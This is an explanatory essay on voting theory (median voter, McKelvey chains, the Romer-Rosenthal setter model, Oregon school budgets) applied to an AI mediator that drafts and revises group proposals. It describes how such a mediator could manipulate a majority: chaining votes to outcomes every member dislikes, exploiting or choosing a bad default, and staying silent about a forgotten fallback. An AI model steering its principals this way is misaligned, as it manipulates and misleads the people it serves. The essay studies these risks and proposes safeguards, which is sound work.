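# How far an AI mediator that keeps revising its proposals can lead a majority

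## Majority votes on several issues, and the mediator who drafts the options

An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts the options a group votes on. It writes a proposal, which becomes the current text if a majority accepts it. The mediator then revises that text and puts the revision to another vote. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, already draft and revise statements for groups. Voting theorists have studied this role for about half a century. They use the term "agenda setter" for whoever alone decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order. The agenda setters they study are mostly committee chairs and party leaders.

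If every step needs a majority, the drafter generally can't take a group far from its starting point on a single issue, because the majority can refuse whatever it dislikes. With two or more issues, the power to refuse protects the majority much less than it seems to. This is due to the geometry of majority preference and doesn't depend on the drafter being deceitful or eloquent.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a voting procedure that fits a mediator well. In each round, an agenda setter puts one proposal to a vote against the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. After the last round, the group implements the winner. The setter has no vote and cannot impose anything, so its only power is choosing what the others vote on.

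### One issue

Voting theorists usually treat options as points in a space with one coordinate for each issue. Each voter has an ideal point, the option that voter likes best. In the simplest version of this spatial model, voters have Euclidean preferences, meaning they prefer whichever of two options is closer to their ideal point. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but it leaves out voters who care far more about one issue than another and voters whose view on one issue depends on how another turns out. The main results hold without the assumption.

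Suppose that three members of a library committee want 0, 2 and 5 extra opening hours a week. A majority prefers 2 hours to every alternative, because the members who want 0 and 2 vote for it over any higher number, and the members who want 2 and 5 vote for it over any lower one. *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making* (Duncan Black, 1948) proves this result, the median voter theorem, for any odd number of voters. The proof assumes only single-peaked preferences, which means that on either side of the ideal point a voter likes options less the further away they lie. A voter need not prefer the nearer of two options on opposite sides of that point.

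An option's win set is the set of options that a majority prefers to it. An option with an empty win set is an unbeaten point, and the unbeaten points together form the core. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) shows that, with Euclidean preferences on a single issue, one option beats another exactly when the median voter prefers it. In the library example, the only unbeaten point is therefore the median, 2 hours. If the default is 5 hours, its win set runs from just above −1 (a cut of one hour) to just below 5. Each text that passes must be nearer to 2 than the text it replaces, though it can be on the other side of 2. The mediator therefore cannot use extra rounds to move the result further from the median.

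Black's theorem does not cover how a mediator chooses which options to propose, because Black took the motions as given and declined to "inquire into the genesis of the motions". If any member may make a proposal, somebody will eventually propose 2 hours, and no later proposal can defeat it. But if only the mediator may make proposals, the committee may never get to vote on 2 hours.

### Two issues and three voters

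The committee now settles opening hours and the book budget together. Each outcome is a point giving the extra hours and then the new money for books in thousands of pounds. Member A wants no change, so A's ideal point is (0,0). Member B wants four extra hours and no new money, so B's is (4,0). Member C wants no extra hours and £3,000, so C's is (0,3). The default is (1,1), one extra hour and £1,000, which looks like a sensible compromise. Any one of three drafts would replace it.

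| Option | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who prefers it to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the default | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.24 | |
| (1,0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.16 | A and B |
| (0,1) | 1.00 | 4.12 | 2.00 | A and C |
| (1.6,1.8) | 2.41 | 3.00 | 2.00 | B and C |

A circle drawn around each member's ideal point and through (1,1) encloses everything that member prefers to the default. The win set is the area where at least two of these circles overlap. It consists of three thin petals that meet at (1,1). One extends down to (1,−1), one left to (−1,1), and one up and to the right to (2.2,2.6). A different pair of members prefers each petal to the default. In Miller's own illustration, which has five voters, the win set has four petals, each preferred by a different majority.

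This cannot happen with a single issue, because every text that beats the current one lies on the same side of it, and the same majority favors moving that way. With two issues, the mediator can choose which majority to satisfy. But Miller proves that different majorities never favor exactly opposite directions, so if a draft beats the default, a draft in exactly the opposite direction from the default does not.

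The downward petal extends below the horizontal axis, into options that cut the book budget. A and B would both accept (1,−0.9), a cut of £900, over the default, although neither wants a cut and all three members would prefer (1,0). Either draft would pass against (1,1), and the mediator chooses which one the committee votes on.

Majority preference can also run in a circle. Compare three drafts:

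- P is (0.5,0), half an hour extra and no money for books.
- Q is (0,1), no extra hours and £1,000.
- R is (2,1.5), two extra hours and £1,500.

A ranks the three drafts P, Q, R; B ranks them R, P, Q; and C ranks them Q, R, P. So P beats Q with the votes of A and B, Q beats R with the votes of A and C, and R beats P with the votes of B and C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it as the standard case in which every individual has a consistent ranking and the majority does not. A mediator can therefore get any of the three drafts voted down by proposing the one that beats it. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no option is unbeaten, a chain of such votes can lead to almost any outcome.

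McKelvey's chain works on myopic voters, who compare the proposal with the default and ignore later rounds. Forward-looking voters consider which final outcome each vote will lead to, and this can reverse the result. Suppose Q is the default and the mediator announces two votes: P against Q, then R against the winner. If all three members are myopic, A and B pass P, and then B and C replace it with R, which is A's least preferred option. A forward-looking A sees that P would lose to R in the second vote but Q would beat R, so A votes against P even though it is A's favorite. C also votes against P, so Q wins both votes.

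### When a group has an unbeaten point

The library committee has no unbeaten point. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the default lies off a median line, the mediator can move the text straight towards the line. This brings the text closer to everyone whose ideal point lies on the line or beyond it, and with an odd number of voters those people are a majority. An option can therefore be unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. With three voters, each side of the triangle ABC is a median line, because two ideal points lie on it and one lies off it. No point lies on all three sides, so every option loses to some other option.

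Charles Plott found the general condition in 1967. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it: an option is unbeaten, at least by nearby options, only if the voters, leaving out one whose ideal point is the option itself, form pairs that pull in exactly opposite directions. Plott assumed a finite number of voters with smooth preferences and at most one ideal point at the option. With Euclidean preferences, each pair must lie on a straight line through the option, one voter on each side. A's ideal point would pass this test if C wanted three hours fewer and no book money, (−3,0), directly opposite B. If C then asked for one pound for books, the symmetry would be gone, although the drafts that could beat A's ideal point would at first differ from it by almost nothing.

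McKelvey and colleagues extend the theorem to a continuous spread of voters and conclude that an unbeaten option would be rare there too, so a large electorate does not by itself make one likely. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, make the stronger claim that without artificial restraints on preferences, majority rule is "almost always in disequilibrium".

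There are exceptions, some of them ordinary. McKelvey and colleagues point out that the pairing is no longer necessary when several voters share an ideal point. Even a small bloc of such voters can hold a group in place. If two members who both want exactly (1,1) join the library committee, any departure from that point displeases them and, because (1,1) lies inside the triangle, at least one of A, B and C. The departure therefore loses by at least three votes to two.

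Voting on each issue separately is a second restraint. If the committee votes separately on hours and books, the median wish is zero on each, so the outcome is (0,0). No proposal that changes only one of the two issues can beat it. Draft R changes both and does beat it, because R is 2.5 from both B and C, while (0,0) is 4 from B and 3 from C. Much of the agenda setter's power therefore comes from the right to combine several issues in one text.

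The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions, without any geometry. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives a case with five voters and three questions. Two voters want "yes" on everything, and each of the other three wants "yes" on only one question, a different one in each case. If they vote on each question separately, all three pass by three votes to two. But if they give the questions equal weight and choose between a package of three "yes" answers and a package of three "no" answers, the "no" package wins by three to two. Miller presents this as a contest between two party platforms, but a mediator that writes the packages could use the same arithmetic to get a majority to reverse three decisions that each have majority support.

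Groups can also require more than a bare majority. Under unanimity, no draft could replace (1,1) in the three-member committee, because every move within or out of the triangle takes the text further from somebody. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that under certain conditions on preferences, no proposal can win 64 per cent of the votes against the mean voter's ideal point. A committee of three does not meet those conditions. Two members make up 67 per cent of the votes, and whatever the text, some two members would agree to replace it. In a large group with opinion suitably spread, a 64 per cent rule would give the members a text that no sequence of drafts could move them away from, but it would also make it harder for the group to change its decision when its members change their minds.

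### Drafting, persuading and deciding

An agenda setter is easy to confuse with an arbitrator or a persuader. An arbitrator hears the parties and decides, with or without their agreement. A persuader changes what people want, which in the spatial model means moving their ideal points. Suppose that the library committee stands at (0,0), somebody would like it to adopt R, and only A prefers (0,0) to R. An arbitrator would impose R. A persuader would talk to A until A wanted more hours and more books. An agenda setter would propose R, and B and C would pass it without A's vote because they already prefer it to (0,0).

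The mediator studied here is an agenda setter in this strict sense. Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* lists several ways to manipulate a committee, including adding or removing alternatives and changing the order of votes. A mediator that drafts the options can do both. Grofman also lists deliberately misstating one's own preferences, which is a method for voters. None of these methods changes what the members actually want.

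In practice, drafting is harder to separate from persuading, because a well-worded draft may win over someone who disliked its substance. The theorems leave out this influence, so any skill at persuasion would add to the drafter's power in those results.

However, a mediator that changes members' minds can lose much of its power to steer the vote. If discussion leads members to see their dispute as a choice along one shared dimension, their preferences become single-peaked and the median is unbeaten again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence consistent with this from deliberative polls, which recorded participants' preferences before and after group discussion, but adds that the idea needs more empirical work.

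## Power from a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

An agenda setter can use a single vote to move a group far from what most members want, provided that rejecting the proposal would leave them worse off. The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). One official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it by simple majority. If they reject it, a default budget takes effect, which the law sets and the official cannot change. The official knows every voter's preferences and wants the largest budget that can pass. Everybody votes, nobody else may make a proposal, and there is no second vote.

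The official need not be selfish. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a superintendent may sincerely believe more schooling is good for the community. A well-meaning mediator with its own view of the best outcome is in the same position.

### One issue

Suppose the median voter wants to spend 50, the default is 20 and the proposer wants 100. With Euclidean preferences, a proposal passes if it is closer to 50 than the default is. The default is 30 away, so anything between 20 and 80 passes. The proposer therefore offers just under 80. The median voter would much rather have 50, but accepts the offer because the only alternative is 20.

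In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the default *d* is lower, the proposer can get almost 2*m* − *d*. Lowering the default by one unit raises the budget by one unit, until the budget reaches the amount the proposer wants.

| Default | Budgets that would pass | Outcome if the proposer wants 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 100 | just under 100 |
| 20 | between 20 and 80 | just under 80 |
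| 40 | between 40 and 60 | just under 60 |
| 50 | none | 50 |
| 70 | between 30 and 70 | 70 |

The proposer has no power when the default is 50, but when the default is 70 it has a different kind of power, which is to block a cut. A majority would vote to cut the budget to 50, but only the proposer can put a cut to the vote, and it prefers 70.

Romer and Rosenthal prove the main result for any single-peaked preferences. As long as the default is below the median, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes. If a voter prefers a larger budget to a default of 20, then 20 is below that voter's ideal point, and a default of 10 is even worse for that voter. The proposer therefore loses no votes when the default is lowered.

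A proposal can pass even when every voter would prefer a different one. If three voters want budgets of 40, 50 and 60 and the default is 0, a budget of 99 passes with the votes of the second and third, although all three would prefer 60. Romer and Rosenthal give a similar example, in which a highway department offers to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one, and if the old one is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one, provided that a new one is worth building.

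They concluded that "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress, could give agencies more bargaining power. Its supporters hoped to cut waste by making agencies justify their whole budgets afresh every few years. But if the alternative to an agency's proposal is no agency, a majority that wants to keep the agency has more reason to accept the proposal.

Extra rounds cannot move a single-issue result further from the median, so the proposer gains nothing from them once a budget of just under 80 has passed. Moving gradually is worse for the proposer than asking for everything at once. If it first passes a budget of 60, that becomes the new default, and the proposer can never get to 80.

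### Several issues

With several issues, the proposer picks the point it likes best in the default's win set. In the library committee example, the default is (1,1). A mediator whose favorite is (4,5), which means four extra hours and £5,000 for books, can get almost to (2.2,2.6) with the votes of B and C. A mediator that wants to cut the book budget by £3,000, with (1,−3) as its favorite, can get almost to (1,−1) with the votes of A and B.

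A bad default is as useful to the mediator as before. Suppose the library would lose four hours a week and £4,000 of its book budget if the proposal were rejected, which puts the default at (−4,−4). The mediator can now propose (4,5) directly and win. B votes for it despite wanting no new money, and C despite wanting no extra hours, although all three members would prefer two extra hours and £1,500 to (4,5). With several issues, further rounds can move the group even further, because the text that has just passed has its own win set.

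### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts nearly met the model's conditions. Each district could raise a certain amount in local taxes without asking the voters, and needed a majority vote to raise more. The amount was a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, plus 6 per cent for every year since. In many districts it was zero. A superintendent in the 1970s could not change what the district had spent in 1916, so the default was outside the proposer's control, as the model requires.

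In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget elections for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district could not keep its schools open on less than about $211 per student. Where voters believed the default was just below that threshold, proposals were 14.3 per cent higher than where they believed it was just above. The average first proposal was $957 per student. Voters did resist excessive proposals. A proposal $50 per student too high would lower the expected "yes" vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

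The districts in that comparison may have differed in ways that income, tax costs and the number of students do not capture. A later rule change allowed a better test. In May 1987, Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" by 56 per cent to 44, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. The new clause, in 50 Constitutions' *Article XI. Corporations and Internal Improvements*, let a school district raise as much for operating costs as it had the year before, without a vote. The default, which had often been near zero, was now at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared budgets before the change with those from 1987 to 1990, and found that the safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is the strongest evidence for the model, because the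 default changed while the districts kept their exclusive right to propose.

The safety net kept schools open, but it also let voters refuse any increase year after year while prices rose. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 of the state's 303 districts had fallen back on it within two years. A default that protects a majority from an ambitious proposer also makes it easier for them to reject a reasonable proposal.

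Not every proposer asks for the most that voters would accept. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1992), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, likewise found that Oregon's large districts were the ones that used low defaults to get more spending than voters wanted.

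The proposer's power also depends on the required share of votes, which determines whom the proposer has to satisfy. In 2000 California lowered the share needed for school building bonds from two-thirds to 55 per cent. School districts then asked for more money and won by smaller margins, and approved spending doubled, according to *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022). In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) fitted a setter model to 7,511 bond votes in eight states. They found that voters prefer classroom space while districts prefer upgrades such as sports facilities. But they also estimated that student achievement in California would have grown 19 per cent less under the two-thirds rule, so the districts' extra power had benefits too.

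### Trying again after a defeat

Oregon's districts could hold another vote if a budget failed. In the 1971–72 sample, 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Romer and Rosenthal had already extended their model to repeated votes in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). There, the proposer knows what people want but not who will turn out to vote. The default stays the same across votes, and voters ignore the possibility of another one. According to Ladha and colleagues' summary of the result, a proposer that wants the highest budget on average should plan a series of proposals, each lower than the last.

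Suppose, for example, that the default is 20, a budget of 70 has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and a budget of 80 has a 50 per cent chance. With only one vote, the proposer should ask for 70, which yields 65 on average (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20), while asking for 80 yields 50. With two votes, it should ask for 80 first. Half the time it gets 80, and otherwise it asks for 70 in the second vote and gets 65 on average, so the overall average is 72.5. Asking for 70 first would yield only 69.5.

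Extra rounds can therefore help a proposer even on a single issue, if the proposer is unsure how the vote will go. A defeat leaves the default as bad as it was before, so the proposer has lost nothing by asking. There is nothing more to gain once a proposal passes, because the default has moved. An AI mediator can redraft very easily, so it could begin with bolder drafts than a school board that has to organize an election each time. This depends on voters not expecting a better offer. A voter who expects a proposal of 70 if 80 fails has a reason to reject 80.

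The Oregon data do not show the predicted decline. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and 3 asked for slightly more. Only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear sign that districts learned from the size of a defeat, though 42 districts are too few to rule it out. Many of the repeated proposals passed anyway, and turnout is one likely reason. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where a budget lost, then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children voted. Some opponents may also have changed their minds as the schools came closer to closing. Persistence seems to have helped these districts, but through a different mechanism from the one in the theory.

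### When the mediator describes or chooses the default

In Romer and Rosenthal's original model, voters know what happens if they reject the proposal. Members of a mediated group often don't, and they may rely on the mediator to tell them. Suppose the true default is 40 but the members believe it is 20. The median voter, who wants 50, will accept 79, because it is 29 away from 50 and the believed default is 30 away. The true default is only 10 away. A majority that is wrong about the default can therefore vote for a change that it would have refused as worse if it had known the truth.

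Something like this happened in Oregon, where part of each school district's default was state aid that averaged $229 per student and would arrive however people voted. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters acted as if almost none of this aid existed. If voters had taken it into account, nearly all of the districts would have been above the threshold for keeping schools open. Districts gained from this ignorance whether or not they had caused it. An AI mediator could gain in the same way by not mentioning a fallback that the members have forgotten.

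Voters who know they are badly informed can be more careful. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a version of the model in which only the setter knows the default, meaning what will follow a rejection. The proposal is then evidence about the default, and the setter has to allow for this when choosing it. A very demanding proposal, for example, might suggest that the mediator thinks the members have no good alternative, or that it wants them to believe so.

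A mediator that can also choose the default has more power. In the numerical example, it would set the default at or below 0 and then get 100 or nearly 100. The default could be that the group publishes nothing if no draft passes, or that the matter goes to a manager whose views the members dislike, so it need not look like a threat. The simplest safeguard is for someone other than the mediator to fix the default before drafting begins and tell the members what it is.

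### Rivals and counterproposals

Rosenthal (1990) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The ban on rival proposals is perhaps its most important restriction. On a single issue, the proposer loses all power once any member can put the median member's preferred policy to a vote.

Even a rival with extreme views can be enough to check the proposer. Suppose that after the vote on the proposal, a member who wants to spend nothing may make one counterproposal. If the proposer has passed 79, the rival can replace it with 22, which is slightly closer to 50. A proposer that expects this will not ask for 79. The further it goes above 50, the further below 50 the rival can go, so its best choice is to propose 50. This works only if the rival wants to move spending in the opposite direction, so a second proposer that also wanted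 100 would not be a check.

Offering several drafts at once could also reduce the proposer's power, since voters would have options besides the proposer's favorite and the default. In the early 1980s, Oregon districts could put two budgets to the vote together. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, derive the prediction that a self-interested setter should offer only one. A mediator that always presents a single draft therefore keeps more power than one that presents several, although the latter would still control which drafts voters see.

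A right to make proposals may be worth little if using it is expensive. Romer and Rosenthal noted that groups favoring low spending had strong reason to challenge the proposer, but that organizing a challenge could cost a great deal. Competition does not always help either. *Political resource allocation*, an article on citizens' initiatives, argues that initiatives do not always bring policy closer to the median voter, because their effect depends on how faithful elected representatives are and how well they know what voters want. Romer and Rosenthal also observe that having a single proposer has advantages: it keeps down the cost of reaching a decision, and it produces one even where open competition would cycle among proposals without settling.

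An AI mediator could make rival proposals much easier to make, for example by drafting a text for any member who asks and putting it to the vote unchanged. On one issue, that would probably bring the group back to the median. On several issues, where there is usually no unbeatable text, whoever makes the last proposal, mediator or rival, can choose their favorite among the texts a majority prefers to the previous one.

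## How a chain of majority votes can lead almost anywhere

A single proposal can move the library committee from (1,1) only into one of the three petals of that text's win set, but a series of proposals can move it much further. The political scientist Richard McKelvey worked out where such a series can end.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumes that voters have Euclidean preferences over two or more issues and that every option loses a majority vote to some other option. A finite sequence of options then leads from any option *x* to any other option *y*, with a majority preferring each option to the one before it. This is true however far apart *x* and *y* are, and even if every voter prefers *x* to *y*. Another sequence leads back from *y* to *x*, so all the options belong to one cycle.

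### Four votes in the library committee

The committee's members, A, B and C, have ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3), where the first coordinate is extra hours and the second is thousands of pounds for books. To find a proposal that two of them will accept, the mediator reflects the current text across the line through their ideal points. The mirror image is as far from each member's ideal point as the current text is. A draft that stops just short of it is slightly closer to both, so both vote for it.

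The line through B and C consists of the points where 3*h* + 4*b* = 12, with *h* for hours and *b* for books. At (1,1) the sum is 7, which is 5 too low. Moving by 0.2 × (3,4) brings the text to the line, at (1.6,1.8), and moving by the same amount again brings it to the mirror image, (2.2,2.6). The lines AB and AC are the two axes, so a reflection across either one only changes the sign of one coordinate. Four reflections give this chain:

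| Vote | New text | Who votes for it | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,1) | | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (2.2,2.6) | B and C | 3.41 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| 2 | (2.2,−2.6) | A and B | 3.41 | 3.16 | 6.02 |
| 3 | (5.99,2.46) | B and C | 6.48 | 3.16 | 6.02 |
| 4 | (−5.99,2.46) | A and C | 6.48 | 10.29 | 6.02 |

The table shows the exact mirror images, where two members would be indifferent. Drafts of (2.19,2.59), (2.19,−2.58), (5.96,2.45) and (−5.95,2.45) fall just short of them, and each beats the previous text by two votes to one. The committee started with £1,000 for books and one extra hour, and ended with £2,450 for books and a cut of almost six hours.

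All three members are much worse off. A's distance from the text rises from 1.41 to 6.48, B's from 3.16 to 10.29 and C's from 2.24 to 6.02. If anyone could put (1,1) to a vote again, it would win unanimously. Members end up worse off because of the votes they lose. B, for example, wins three votes but gains almost nothing from them, and the fourth vote then moves the text seven units further from B.

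### Why the chain never runs out

The three ideal points form a triangle with (1,1) inside it. No text can lie beyond all three sides at once, even if the sides are extended into full lines, so at least one side always has both the current text and (1,1) on its inner side. Reflecting the text across that line moves it further from (1,1), because (1,1) is on the same side of the line as the old text.

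The mediator can repeat this any number of times. If it always picks the furthest side that qualifies, each reflection adds at least 4 to the squared distance from (1,1), so the distance grows without limit. In the chain above, which follows this rule, the squared distance goes from 0 to 4, 14.4, 27.0 and 51.0. Stopping just short of each mirror image makes almost no difference.

The mediator moves the text far out only to reach its real target. Once the text is far enough away, at least two members will be closer to the target than to the text, and they will vote for the target. A mediator whose target is (4,5) can't reach it from (1,1) in a single vote, but can propose it after the third vote. A and C will accept because the text is then at (5.99,2.46), which is even further from what they want. A mediator whose target is (1,−3) can propose it after the fourth vote, and A and B will accept.

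*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) makes the same argument about outward steps for any odd number of voters, using median lines instead of the sides of a triangle. If no option is unbeaten, there are three median lines that surround a central point, and the mediator can always reflect the text outwards across one of them. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a blog post about the theorem, shows such a step with five voters. The proposer draws a line through two voters' ideal points, with a third voter beyond it and the current policy on the near side. A new policy straight across the line, and closer to it than the old one, wins the votes of all three.

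Miller completes the proof. The chain eventually reaches a text so far out that the starting text beats it, which closes a cycle. Any two cycles that share an option form one larger cycle, and combining cycles this way eventually produces one that includes every option.

### What later papers added

The result also holds without Euclidean preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that each voter's preferences can be represented by a continuous utility function and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any region, however small. A chain of majority votes then connects almost any two options, and it can end at one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The cycle could fail to cover the whole space only if extremely restrictive conditions held at the cycle's boundary. The theorem also covers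 other voting rules, such as weighted voting that cannot tie, as long as exactly one side can win however the voters divide into two camps.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is about texts that change continuously instead of in jumps. Miller notes that people often confuse it with McKelvey's. In the library example, B and C both support a gradual move from (1,1) to (1.6,1.8), on the line between them, but going further in that direction would move the text away from both. McKelvey's chain gets past this point by jumping over the line in a single vote. According to Miller, a continuous path with two issues has to stay more or less within the Pareto set, here the triangle, which contains the options that cannot be changed without making somebody worse off.

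A mediator that could make only very small edits would therefore have much less power when there are only two issues. That protection may not hold with more issues. McKelvey and Schofield (1986), in *Structural instability of the core*, argue that with enough issues, cycles almost always spread through the whole space. By their formula, three issues are enough under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters.

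A related question is how many issues it takes before an unbeaten point almost never exists. Jeffrey Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs on this question were incorrect and derived the numbers their method actually implies. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, traces the error to a 1983 paper by Schofield and a 1986 paper by McKelvey and Schofield, so it does not affect Schofield's 1978 theorem or McKelvey's theorems of 1976 and 1979.

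Saari then found the exact numbers. For simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the answer is still two issues, but the correction matters for stricter rules. If a proposal needs 30 of 35 votes, McKelvey and Schofield's formula implies that unbeaten points almost never exist with 26 issues, but Saari shows that they can exist and survive small changes in preferences. His rough explanation for why the numbers are so large is that the 5 opponents of a text that passed with 30 votes must win over 25 of its supporters to replace it, and each supporter may want a concession on a different issue. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the opponents may need to win over only one supporter.

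### From the theorem to a mediator's power

McKelvey concluded that an agenda setter could almost always get any outcome. Feld and colleagues report that he attached two conditions: the setter knows every voter's preferences, and voters always vote according to them. He also anticipated that forward-looking voters would reduce the setter's power. Feld and colleagues list several other limits, most of which they say he recognized but did not explore. An AI mediator would have the power that the theorem suggests only if five premises hold.

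The theorem applies only if every possible proposal would lose a vote to some other proposal. This is usually true under simple majority rule with several issues.

The mediator must also know precisely what all the members want. If B really wants 3.9 extra hours instead of 4, a difference of six minutes a week, B will vote against (2.19,2.59) and the draft will fail. The mediator could allow for such errors by stopping further short of the mirror image, but then it would probably have to hold more votes. It could also try again after a defeat.

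The chain works only if members are myopic and vote for a new text even when it is barely better for them. In the first vote, (2.19,2.59) is 0.0025 units closer to B's ideal point than the existing text, equivalent to £2.50 for books or nine seconds of opening time a week. If B preferred to keep the existing text unless a change was clearly worthwhile, this draft would fail. B might also reject it after considering what the mediator could propose next. But not every theory of agenda power requires myopia. Ali and colleagues derive a setter's power from a different property of the choice problem, and their result also applies to forward-looking voters.

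The chain works only if each text that passes becomes the new default and the original default does not come back at the end. Feld and colleagues point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the last vote. The final outcome must then beat the status quo directly, so extra rounds gain the setter nothing over a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In the library example, a final vote between (−5.95,2.45) and (1,1) would undo the chain. Such a vote is an easy safeguard for a mediated group, since it adds only one round and doesn't require knowing what the mediator is trying to do.

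Finally, the number of rounds and the amount a draft can change must be unlimited. The theorem guarantees a finite number of votes but doesn't give the number, which can be impractically large. The changes can also be drastic. The second vote turns an increase of about £2,600 in the book budget into a cut of about the same size, and the fourth turns six extra hours into six fewer. A committee that refused such reversals would block this chain. So would a practical constraint, such as a book budget too small to cut by £2,600. The theorem rules out such constraints by assuming that every point in the space is a possible outcome.

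### Where the chain cannot start

On a single issue, a majority's preferences cannot form a cycle when voters have single-peaked preferences, so the chain has nothing to work with.

Plott's symmetry condition has the same effect with several issues. Feld and colleagues restate a theorem by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich that if voters have Euclidean preferences and there is an unbeaten point, one option beats another exactly when it is closer to that point. If C wanted (−3,0), A's ideal point, (0,0), would be unbeaten, and a mediator starting from (1,1) could never pass a text more than 1.41 away from it, however many rounds it had. If the symmetry were broken even slightly, McKelvey's theorem would apply. Miller calls this sudden change puzzling, but the outward steps would be so small that the mediator would need a huge number of them to get far.

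A stricter voting rule can also protect the group. The Catholic Church adopted a two-thirds rule for electing popes in 1179, after simple majorities had several times led to conflict between a pope and a rival. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979, as Miller explains, that with *m* issues and *n* voters there is always an unbeaten option if a proposal needs more than *m*/(*m*+1) × *n* votes to win. This means more than two-thirds of the votes for two issues, three-quarters for three and ten-elevenths for ten. At or below that threshold, some arrangements of ideal points have no unbeaten option.

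For two issues, the proof uses the same fact about triangles as the chain does. If a proposal needs *k* votes and no option is unbeaten, there must be three lines that form a triangle, each with at least *k* ideal points on or beyond it. No voter can be on or beyond all three lines, so each voter is counted at most twice. So 3*k* is at most 2*n*, which means *k* is at most two-thirds of *n*.

A group of four therefore always has an unbeaten option on two issues, because a majority of four is three votes, or 75 per cent. Suppose that a fourth member, D, joins the library committee and wants four extra hours and £3,000, or (4,3). The text (2,1.5) is now halfway between A and D and also halfway between B and C. Any change takes it further from at least one member of each pair, so no change can get three votes. Larger groups with an even number of members don't have this guarantee, and Miller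 finds that with six or more members an unbeaten option is unlikely under simple majority rule.

Greenberg's threshold gets closer to unanimity with every added issue. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 per cent rule works for any number of issues, but it depends on how opinion is distributed. The group must be very large, and for any two options, a straight line (or a plane, with more issues) must separate the ideal points of those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Euclidean preferences meet this condition. The distribution of ideal points must also be log-concave. A bell curve is log-concave, and so is an even spread over a region without dents, but a distribution split into widely separated camps is not. Under these conditions, the exact limit on the share of voters who prefer another option to the mean voter's ideal point is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent. With only two issues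 and an even spread of opinion, the limit is five-ninths, or about 56 per cent.

The required majority can be even smaller in particular cases. Miller examined two computer-generated examples, each with 435 voters and two issues. The voters formed no clusters in one example and two camps of nearly equal size in the other. In both, there was an option that no proposal could beat when 230 votes, or only 53 per cent, were needed to win. So even a polarized large group might be able to protect itself with a rule only slightly stricter than a simple majority, though two examples are not enough to show how often this works.

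An unbeaten option protects a group only if the group adopts it. Fiorina and Shepsle give an example with four voters and five options, in which a proposal needs three votes. Four of the options form a circle in which each beats the next. The fifth neither beats nor loses to any of them, so no proposal can replace it if it is the default. If the default is one of the others, a mediator can lead the group around the circle indefinitely, and the fifth option would not pass even if somebody proposed it. A group that adopts a stricter rule should therefore choose its first default carefully, because a bad one may be harder to escape than under simple majority rule.

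### Would votes really follow such a path?

The theorem proves that a path exists, but it doesn't prove that a committee left to itself would follow it. In the library example, unguided votes would be much more likely to bring the text back towards the middle. The win set of (1,1) has an area of about 2.2, while that of (−5.99,2.46) has an area of more than 130. If members made proposals at random, (1,1) would beat most of them and the distant text would soon lose.

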